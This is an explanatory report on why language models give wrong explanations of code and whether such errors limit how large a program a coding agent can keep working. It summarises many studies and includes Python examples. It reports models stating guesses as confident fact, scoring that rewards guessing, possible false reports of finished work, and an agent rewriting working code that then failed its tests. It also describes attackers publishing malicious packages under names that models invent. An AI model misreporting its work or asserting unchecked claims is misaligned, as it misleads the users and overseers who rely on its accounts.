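# Wrong AI Explanations of Complex Code and the Size of Programs Agents Can Build

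## Code, explanations of code and the proposed limit on size

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. They can also explain in ordinary language what an existing program does, and the explanations read fluently whether or not they are true. For some years only human programmers used these explanations. Models now also work as agents, which read, run and edit code over many steps with little supervision. An agent relies on its own explanation of the code to decide what to change, so if the explanation is wrong, the change may be wrong too. This has led to the hypothesis that errors in explanations may limit how large a program an agent can build and keep working.

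### Programs, models and agents

Source code is text in a programming language, such as Python, that a computer can carry out. Programmers divide it into functions, named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result, and group related functions into modules. In Python each file is a module. All the source files of one project form its codebase, or repository. A piece of code that uses another piece has a dependency on it. The other piece may be in the same codebase or in a package, a bundle of code that someone else wrote and published. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. Programmers keep tests to catch regressions, which occur when a change in one part of the code breaks a feature elsewhere that used to work.

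A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. The maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time is its context window. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, models are also stateless, meaning they retain nothing from one call to the next. To continue a conversation, the surrounding software has to resend all of it at every turn.

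The software surrounding an agent's model is called the harness. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the wording that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. When the model requests a tool in the agreed format, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model stops or the harness stops it. Because the harness resends the conversation, a sentence the model wrote about the code early in a task, whether true or false, can come back as input many steps later, alongside the code itself.

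People also want explanations for their own use. In *Linear walkthroughs*, Willison describes having an agent write a small slide-presentation program, releasing the code, and then realising that he had no idea how it worked. A second agent wrote a guided tour of all six source files. Willison told it to insert code excerpts by running a command instead of retyping them, since retyping could introduce mistakes. This precaution protects the quoted code but doesn't prevent mistakes in the text between the excerpts.

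### A wrong explanation of a short program

The following program calculates invoices for a shop that sells in several countries.

```python
from functools import cache

@cache
def load_settings(country):   # in full: reads the country's file
    return {"tax": 0.20, "currency": "EUR"}

def total(price, settings):
    return price * (1 + settings["tax"])

def invoice(price, country):
    return total(price, load_settings(country))

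def receipt_header(shop, country):
    settings = load_settings(country)
    settings["shop"] = shop
    return settings["shop"] + ", " + settings["currency"]
```

The curly brackets create a dictionary, Python's name for a table of labelled values. This one holds a tax rate of 20% and a currency. The function `invoice` fetches the dictionary for a country and adds the tax to a price. The function `receipt_header` also fetches the dictionary, writes the shop's name into it, and returns a line of text for the top of a receipt.

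Here is an explanation of the kind a model might produce (it is made up for this example):

> `load_settings` provides the tax rate and currency for a country. It builds a new dictionary on each call, so `receipt_header` can add the shop's name to its copy without changing any invoice.

The explanation is wrong because of the word `@cache` above the function. It would be right for the function's own two lines, since the line with the curly brackets creates a new dictionary whenever Python runs it. But `@cache` makes Python store the result of the first call for each country and return that stored result on later calls. Three calls in a row go as follows.

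1. `invoice(100, "FR")` asks for the French settings. The cache is empty, so Python runs `load_settings` and creates a dictionary. The cache keeps a reference to it, which is a pointer to the dictionary and not a duplicate. `invoice` receives the same dictionary and returns 100 × 1.20 = 120.
2. `receipt_header("Lyon", "FR")` asks for the French settings again. Python skips the function and returns the dictionary from the earlier call. The line `settings["shop"] = shop` writes "Lyon" into it, so the stored dictionary now has three entries.
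3. `invoice(100, "FR")` receives that altered dictionary. `total` reads only the tax rate, which is still 0.20, and the result is 120 as before.

Two rules of the language produce this behaviour. The first is that the cache keeps references to return values, according to the *functools* page of Python's documentation, which advises against caching any function that has to create a separate changeable object on each call. The second is that giving a value a name never copies the value, as Batchelder explains in *Facts and myths about Python names and values*. If two names refer to one dictionary, a change made through either name shows up under both. Experienced programmers make this mistake too. In 2018 someone proposed on Python's issue tracker that the cache should store a full copy of each result. The Python developer vstinner (2018) replied that copying would be inefficient and could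 defeat the purpose of a cache, and preferred to add a warning to the documentation.

So the explanation's middle sentence is false. Its last sentence is true, but not for the reason the explanation gives. The shop's name does no harm because no invoice uses it. The program gives correct results, and nothing in a normal run contradicts the explanation.

### Four ways for an explanation to be wrong

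An explanation is a set of claims in ordinary language about what code does, why it does it or what depends on it. The one above contains at least four, and a reader could check each against the code. Researchers who grade explanations also break the question of whether one is right into smaller questions. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) split a model's summary into sentences and judge each one separately. In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take an answer that the project's own developers accepted and turn it into a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. With either method, an explanation can be right on some points and wrong on others.

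The simplest failure is an invented reference to a file, function or package that does not exist. An explanation of the shop program might attribute the fresh copies to a function `copy_settings` in `utils.py`. A search for the name would show within seconds that there is no such function.

A misreading is a false claim about real code that the model has found. The sentence about fresh copies is an example. It names a real function and describes most of its behaviour correctly, so searching for the name only confirms that the function exists. Someone has to trace the code or run a suitable experiment to expose the error. Most of the errors that researchers have measured in explanations of code are misreadings.

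Omission is harder to detect, because every sentence in the explanation may be true. "`load_settings` provides the tax rate and currency for a country" is correct, but it leaves out the cache. That explanation is good enough for someone who wants to read the tax rate but dangerous for someone who wants to change it. Checking the sentences one at a time cannot find an omission, but a checklist can. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) takes points off an answer for omitting relevant facts, and takes off more for false or fabricated ones.

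Finally, an explanation can give an unsupported account of why the code is as it is. "The developers added the cache because reading the settings files slowed down the checkout page" may be true, but the sixteen lines contain no evidence for or against it. Any surviving evidence is in old messages, design documents or someone's memory. Bae and colleagues class claims about purpose or use that nobody can verify from the code separately from misreadings, and consider them more deceptive because they present a guess as a fact. An agent that accepts such a claim may remove the cache, expecting only to lose speed. If some other part of the program relies on receiving the same dictionary every time, that part will break.

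Many authors would call some or all of these failures hallucinations, but they disagree about which. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) uses the word only for invented facts, mainly code that refers to functions or packages that do not exist, and distinguishes these from bugs. The title's claim depends on this narrow definition, because an invented function causes an error as soon as the code runs, while other mistakes may not. An explanation never runs, so an invented reference in prose causes no such error, but a reader can easily catch it by searching for the name. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses a slightly broader definition that also includes false descriptions of how a real library's functions and objects work, but not syntax errors, which it compares to bad grammar.

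Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, test generated code by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair it without replacing what it is built on. A sorting function that stops one element too early is an ordinary error, because the debugger could fix it. Code that loads a module that does not exist is a hallucination, because no debugging will help. They also count as hallucination a claim that real code has behaviour it lacks, which would include the fresh copies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word more broadly for plausible falsehoods in general, including those that contradict a text the model has been given. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, acknowledge that telling hallucinations from ordinary mistakes remains difficult, because both appear as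 wrong output.

Because of this disagreement, two studies can report very different hallucination rates for the same model if one counts only inventions and the other counts every false claim. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" in the broad sense, to mean a confident statement that is false or unsupported, and notes where a study counts more narrowly. The specific names are more useful where the kind of error matters.

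### A change that rests on the false claim

Suppose the shop starts selling to charities, which pay no tax, and its owner asks an agent to add this. With the explanation above in its context, the agent writes:

```python
def charity_invoice(price, country):
    settings = load_settings(country)
    settings["tax"] = 0
    return total(price, settings)
```

A test confirms that `charity_invoice(100, "FR")` returns 100, but the call also sets the tax rate to zero in the one dictionary that all French sales share. The next ordinary customer in France then gets an invoice for 100 instead of 120. The code would be correct if every caller got a fresh copy of the dictionary, and it follows the same pattern as `receipt_header`, which has always worked.

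The failure appears in `invoice`, which nobody touched. It affects France but not Germany, because the cache holds a separate dictionary for each country. Restarting the program empties the cache and the failure disappears, but it returns with the next charity sale. Tests that check ordinary invoices before charity invoices will pass, but the same tests will fail in the opposite order. An agent that investigates the missing tax with the false claim still in its context may well look for the fault in `invoice` or `total`, which are both correct, and change one of them.

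The proper fix only requires writing `dict(load_settings(country))` in the new function, which makes a copy. Checking for the problem beforehand would also have been easy, but it was hard to know that there was something to check. The Python expression `load_settings("FR") is load_settings("FR")` tests whether two calls return the same object, and here it returns `True`.

### From wrong explanations to a limit on size

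In sixteen lines, a careful reader can see the cache and every function that uses it. In a codebase where four hundred functions in ninety files call `load_settings`, nobody sees all that at a glance. The argument for a limit on size generalises from this, in four steps:

1. Explanations that models give of code contain errors.
2. Agents act on those explanations when they change the code.
3. The larger the program, the more facts about the rest of it an agent must get right to make one change safely.
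4. Beyond some size, therefore, an agent's changes break more than they repair.

The proposed limit is on how much code an agent can keep in working order while adding to it, not on how much it can produce, since an agent can always add another file. Any such limit would depend on the model and harness, and a better model or better tools could change it.

"Size" can mean several things here. Lines of code are easy to count but a poor guide to difficulty. A file with tax rates for two hundred countries is long, but changing one line of it rarely requires knowledge of the others. Coupling, the degree to which changing one part requires knowing about other parts, is more relevant to the argument. The shared dictionary couples every function that alters it to every function that reads it, which a line count would not show. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher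 Andrej Karpathy said that models kept misunderstanding the code of nanochat, a project with rather little code in which "everything has to be very precisely arranged". By his account, they interpreted the code as if it did things the usual way, which it did not. This is one programmer's impression of that year's models, but it shows how a small program can be hard to explain. One can also measure a program by the number of requirements it has to satisfy, or by working time, usually the time a skilled person would need to build it. These measures often rise together, but evidence of a limit on one is not automatically evidence of a limit on another.

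Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Errors in explanations do little damage if the agent tests them by running the code before relying on them, as the one-line check above would have done. The number of facts per change need not grow with the program. Programmers divide software into modules so that someone can work on one part while knowing little about the rest. If they succeed, changing a million-line program may require no more knowledge than changing a small one. More mistakes per change also don't by themselves lead to a point where the agent does damage faster than it can repair it. That also depends on how many of the mistakes tests catch and how reliably the agent fixes them.

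An agent may fail on a large program because the relevant code does not fit in its context window, because the request was vague, or because the money ran out. Such failures would show a limit on size, but not that wrong explanations cause it. A failed project supports the hypothesis only if it contains changes like `charity_invoice`, in which the agent got a fact about existing code wrong and built on it. A large program that an agent has built and kept working counts against a limit at that size, even if some of the agent's explanations were wrong.

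## Why a model states a guess as a fact

The false claim in the shop example, that `load_settings` builds a new dictionary on each call, is what many programmers would expect from the function's name and its two lines. A language model produces such a sentence by predicting one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the surrounding software adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities come from training on a vast amount of text and code, in which a function that returns a dictionary written in curly brackets nearly always returns a new one. `@cache` can shift the probabilities towards the correct sentence, but if it doesn't outweigh the more common pattern, the sentence will be wrong and sound as certain as a correct one.

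### Names and comments as cues

Names and comments are good evidence of what most code does, because programmers usually choose ones that fit. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives a small example of how heavily a model can rely on them. A model explained a function called `binomialCoefficient` mainly from its name, which belongs to a textbook formula, and paid little attention to the statements. When the researchers removed the name and cluttered the code, the model worked through it step by step instead.

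Renaming functions and variables consistently doesn't change a program's behaviour, so researchers can use it to measure the influence of names alone. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models a function and two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to an unrelated function. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time, even when placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` replaced the names. When the names came from the unrelated function, its accuracy fell to 76%. The older GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 93% to 52%, close to chance. Because GPT-4o-mini did just as well with placeholders, its drop in accuracy came from being misled by the wrong names rather than from losing the information in the original ones.

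Shen and colleagues also asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as number or list, in code where nearby lines made the type clear. Here, however, a misleading name did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy.

Names matter more for questions about purpose. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models summarise classes, which are bundles of data and functions, before and after replacing the names. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line. Scores for solutions to programming contests barely changed (73.4 to 70.1 for GPT-4o), probably because such code already uses names like `a` and `n` and follows well-known algorithms. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so small differences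 mean little.

The same researchers found signs that names can trigger memorised answers. They changed the inputs of published test programs so that the correct outputs changed too. Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output on nine contest programs, but on only three when the names were misleading.

Comments can mislead in the same way. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short programs with planted comments that contradicted the code. Accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on average. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, the comments lowered its accuracy on one set of programs from 65% to 46%, and telling it to ignore them made almost no difference. When it wrote out its steps first, its accuracy fell only from 94% to 87%.

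Lam and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which generate a long working text before the answer. These mostly withstood misleading comments, but a plausible false hint about the result could still derail some of them. On the same programs, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 100% to 72%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point. Such a difference between two models of the same period suggests that training can remove much of the weakness. (Predicting output also requires tracing the code, which has difficulties of its own.)

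People can make the same error, though perhaps less often with experience. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small open models with 50 computer science undergraduates on short functions. Misleading names cut the best model's accuracy from 64% to 52%, while the students' overall accuracy went from 40% to 38%. Beginners did worse with misleading names, but the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%. Each group had so few students that this rise may be due to chance.

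Most of these models are old. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that a more recent one, Claude Opus 4.6, did better on readable code, where it corrected wrong names in every test. It failed after obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to read. In all 12 runs restoring a scrambled physics simulation, the model used the name `attraction` for a force that pushes points apart, even though nine runs included instructions to check the names. In 15 of the 17 runs where wrong names remained, the comments or surrounding text described the operation correctly. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, the model kept the wrong names in only one run in five. This is a one-person study of two programs, but it shows that a model can put a false name in the code and a true description next to it.

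According to *NameTrap* (2026), misleading names alone can still lead current coding agents to write insecure code when they complete an unfinished file.

### Following a false description without believing it

Many projects contain an instruction file that tells agents how the code works and what conventions to follow. These files go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project and followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

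Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway, so the cause was mostly not a misreading. Anyone who looked only at the finished changes could easily have blamed the agent's understanding of the code. Its harness presents the file as instructions that the model must follow, whereas the code arrives as tool output, which models are trained to rank lower. When Xu and Wu added one sentence giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

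An agent can still do damage by following the file. In 20 of 80 runs without the added sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match it, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Agents handle a stale file better when it points to something that no longer exists. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents fixed the assigned bug in nearly every run despite outdated instructions. They recovered in 130 of the 133 cases where they encountered those instructions, usually after searching the repository. An outdated test command was more misleading. In 64 of 80 runs, the command ran no tests at least once, but the shell reported success, so Claude Code received no error.

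### Why training produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, offers a general explanation for confident falsehoods, with one part for each of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text and becomes a base model. Post-training then uses further examples and rewards to teach the base model to answer questions and carry out tasks.

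The argument about pretraining shows that a base model can produce errors even if its training text contains none. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Now use the model as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid texts from the training distribution and half of it falsehoods drawn at random from E. If m is the share of texts that it misjudges, then the rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies:

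error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ, the miscalibration at that threshold, is the gap between the share of training text above 1/|E| and the share of the model's own output above it.

The bound follows from the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong.

- **It accepts a falsehood.** Every accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|. So if the classifier accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model generates them at least a tenth of the time.
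- **It rejects a valid text.** Suppose that rejected texts make up a tenth of the training distribution. A calibrated model then also puts a tenth of its own output below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two contributions gives 2m, because each kind of text makes up half of the test mixture.

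A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text never mentions that birthday, no classifier can do better than chance, and m is one half. A calibrated base model that names a date will then almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive an error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

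The bound depends on calibration, which post-training can remove. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated to its training text, so δ is large and the bound does not imply any errors. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

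Some facts about code are arbitrary, as birthdays are. A model that has never seen a company's code can only guess whether the code stores prices in cents or in euros. Gao and colleagues accordingly list private codebases among the settings where hallucinations are more likely. But once an agent has opened the relevant file, the answer is in its context window. A wrong answer is then more like another example from Kalai and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word first, correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, meaning one that does not fit the task well. The birthday calculation therefore does not give an error rate for explanations of code that an agent has read.

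The paper *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework in which Kalai and Vempala first developed this argument in 2024 has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could appear in the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Taken literally, this definition would make a correct explanation of unpublished code a hallucination. The 2025 version is less open to this objection because it lets the analyst decide which texts are valid, but it still assumes that every training text is valid. In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical".

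### Why a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way developers score models encourages guessing. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy even at p = 0.01. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore favour models that guess.

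Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). The table shows the expected score for answering under several thresholds. Abstaining always scores zero.

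| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% confidence | Score at 95% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and passes if its change satisfies the project's tests. An agent that stopped and said it could not tell whether `load_settings` returns a fresh copy would score the same as one that broke the program. RubberDuckBench is closer to the proposed rule because it takes off more points for false claims than for omissions.

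The arithmetic is correct, but it shows the best strategy for a test-taker, not how much of a real model's overconfidence comes from scoring. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing them, and the paper includes no such experiment.

An agent can also check instead of guessing or abstaining. A one-line check settles the question about `load_settings`, and simple right-or-wrong scoring rewards the check if it makes a correct repair more likely. Kalai and colleagues reply that access to search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question. The argument is therefore strongest where a check is impossible or takes a lot of time or compute, or where nothing prompts the agent to make one. It may also apply to false reports of finished work.

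### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Some researchers go further than Kalai and colleagues and argue that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024) among them. The usual kind of proof constructs an input that a given model gets wrong. For code, one could take a fixed model that always gives a definite answer and write a program that contains a copy of it. The program runs the copy on the question "Will this program print yes or no?" and then prints the opposite of the answer, so whatever the model predicts about this program is false.

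The construction works against any such model, however large or well trained, but it shows only that at least one bad input exists. It gives no error rate for the code people write, which rarely contains a copy of the model reading it. It also doesn't work against a model that may answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that has only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. The system has little practical use, but it never hallucinates because it declines to answer anything else.

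The proof also does not establish a limit on the size of program an agent can build. An agent that uses the defeated model could run the contrived program and read its output. Someone could write another program to defeat the whole agent, but that would also be a single contrived case. Finding out whether agents misread ordinary software often enough to matter requires measurement.

### What a model's confidence reveals

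Wrong explanations would do less harm if they came with a reliable warning. A calibrated source would be right about 80% of the time when it reported 80% confidence. The probability a model gives each token it writes is an imperfect measure of confidence in a claim, because it partly reflects the wording. A true claim can have many equally good wordings, each with a low probability, while a false claim may get a high probability because it follows a stock phrase. Gao and colleagues list overconfidence among the field's open problems because it makes hallucinations harder to detect.

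In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) looks for a better signal inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Klassert collected the hidden states of four models while they wrote programs, and ran tests to find out which programs were correct. Klassert then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict correctness from the hidden states.

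The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, which means they ranked a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time. So the hidden states contain information about likely errors that a reader of the output doesn't see. By contrast, Klassert cites earlier work in which estimates based on output probabilities were often poorly calibrated.

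When Klassert mixed correct and incorrect programs, the probes were much less reliable at predicting which lines were faulty than at judging whole programs. For programs already known to be wrong, the three lines ranked most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. The probes also lost accuracy when Klassert applied them to other kinds of tasks, and Klassert expects this problem to remain for real software projects.

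These results suggest that some confident errors are avoidable, because a harness with access to the hidden states could use a probe's signal to decide when to run a check. But the results concern code that the models wrote, whose correctness a test can check, and they don't establish that a similar probe would catch a false statement about existing code.

### Invented packages

An invented reference in code is usually easier to catch than a misreading, but an invented package name can lead to an attack. Programmers download packages from public collections, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload to these collections, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. According to Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Joseph Spracklen and other researchers analysed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the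 packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. (The article wrongly gives these figures as the rates for Python and JavaScript.) These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the rate in current agents, which can also look up a package before using it.

The models often invented the same name again when the researchers repeated a request, which makes an attack practical. An attacker can collect code from a model, note which packages don't exist, and upload malicious code under one of those names. When the model later suggests that name to someone else, the download succeeds. Checking the name against a list of existing packages no longer helps, because the malicious package is now on it. Spracklen therefore recommends vetted lists and further training on packages known to be good.

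Without an attacker, such errors are rarely serious. Willison ranks them as the least dangerous because running the code exposes them. A person can pass the error message back to the model, and an agent will often see it and fix the code unprompted. Invented names may even help find the right ones. De-Hallucinator, a tool described in Communications of the ACM, takes a function name the model made up, finds real functions in the project with similar names, and adds them to the prompt for another attempt.

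The package attack is an exception to Willison's argument because it removes the error message. He worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, especially since good names and convincing comments can make it look trustworthy. One example is `charity_invoice`, which passed its own test.

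## Working out what code does without running it

A reader who doesn't trust names and comments has to trace the code, which means following it in the order the computer would run it. At every step the reader needs to know which line runs next and what each variable holds. A condition determines which branch runs. Another function may have changed shared data, such as the tax settings. An exception, Python's signal that an operation has failed, can end a function before it returns anything. A mistake about any of these can make a claim about the code's behaviour false.

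### A loop traced by hand

Suppose the shop sells mugs and uses this function to process orders:

```python
stock = {"mugs": 10}

def ship(orders):
    shipped = 0
    for quantity in orders:
        if quantity > stock["mugs"]:
            continue                  # skip this order
        stock["mugs"] -= quantity
        shipped += 1
    return shipped
```

The call `ship([4, 3, 5, 2, 1])` goes through the loop five times.

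| Order | Mugs before | Enough mugs? | Mugs after | `shipped` |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 4 | 10 | yes | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | yes | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | no | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 4 |

The function returns 4. If the reader makes one subtraction error and writes 2 mugs instead of 3 after the second order, the order for 2 mugs uses up the stock, the last order no longer fits, and the reader gets 3. If the error had produced 4 mugs instead, the reader would still get 4, although the stock count would be wrong from then on. So a correct final answer doesn't prove that the trace was correct.

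A second identical call returns 0, because the first one left no mugs in the shared dictionary. With ten mugs in stock again, `ship([4, "3"])` ships the first order and then fails with a `TypeError`, because Python can't compare the text "3" with a number. The caller gets no count, but the stock is down four mugs. The explanation "`ship` returns the number of orders shipped" leaves out all of this.

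### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it must process all five orders before the first token of the answer. If it writes out the table first, each row requires only the row above it and one pass through the loop. The finished rows stay in the context window, where the model can reuse them. Reasoning models do something similar in the text they write before answering.

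The function is eight lines long whether there are five orders or five thousand, but the table needs a row for each order. The work of tracing grows with the number of steps the program carries out, not with the length of its code.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Without tools, the models had to predict each program's final output for a shorter and a longer run. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after that loop. In one example, the loop ran 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, each with high reasoning and with minimal or no reasoning.

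| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Reasoning made the largest difference. The drop from shorter to longer runs is harder to interpret, because the longer inputs also led to different branches and different values. The questions about variables had the added difficulty of asking for several values at once. All the programs were contest solutions or textbook algorithms except one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best model answered only 6 of 120 questions about that routine correctly.

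*Debugging code world models* (2026) shows how a long trace can go wrong in Code World Model (CWM), which Meta trained on records of Python programs running. The model had to follow up to 128 simple commands, such as swapping two variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64. It mostly failed by writing down the wrong next command, which made every later state wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct command at each step, CWM still reached the right final state 90% of the time after 128 steps. So it could work out what each command did, but it lost track of which command came next. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes the same model as reliable at predicting Python execution line by line.

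A model doesn't always need a full trace. For example, if the stock covers every order, `ship` returns the number of orders. But a model may also skip a loop and estimate its result, and according to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), this leaves it uncertain about the values in between. Chen and colleagues could not tell from the answers which method a model had used. In a small trial with 12 difficult programs, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct general rule about each program, and it got 26 of 36 answers right, compared with 24 without the rule, a difference too small to mean much.

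### Rice's theorem

A trace shows what happens for one input, if the program finishes. Explanations often make broader claims, such as "`ship` never lets the stock fall below zero". The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can correctly check such claims for every program. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do and not how their text looks.

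The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a function returns 120. Take any program P and write a function that first runs P and then returns 120. This function returns 120 exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

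Rice's theorem applies equally to language models, conventional code-analysis tools and people working by any fixed method, so by itself it sets no limit for models that human programmers don't also face. It also doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case. For example, the claim about `ship` is true because the function subtracts a quantity only if the stock is at least that large. In most of the experiments described here, the researchers obtained the correct answers by running the programs, so Rice's theorem doesn't explain why a model got one wrong.

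### Small changes to familiar programs

CRUXEval is a widely used test of tracing. It consists of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, and the model has to predict what a function returns for a given input. The strongest models score about 99%. But the functions and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on altered versions of the test problems in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* In one experiment they kept the functions and gave each ten new inputs. In another they kept the inputs and rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding lines that never run. They also replaced the variable names with common names from unrelated projects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three strongest models. Its third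 column shows how often a model was right on all ten new inputs for a function.

| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs | Rewritten code | New names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 80 | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97 | 97 | 83 | 88 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model. Spiess and colleagues suspect that OpenAI made GPT-5 Nano by compressing a larger model, and that compression made it less dependent on familiar examples. The amount of reasoning could also explain the gap. The researchers used each model's default settings and don't report how much GPT-5.2 reasoned. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, changing only the reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score by about 50 percentage points.

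GPT-5.2's score also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions to watch for exceptions and keep track of types, its accuracy on the original functions and inputs fell from 99% to 76%. It wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, but the cause of the remaining errors is unclear. GPT-5.2 scored 99% when the code, input and prompt all matched the published test, but 76% to 80% after a change to any one of them. This suggests that it had partly memorized the benchmark, although the study didn't test for that directly.

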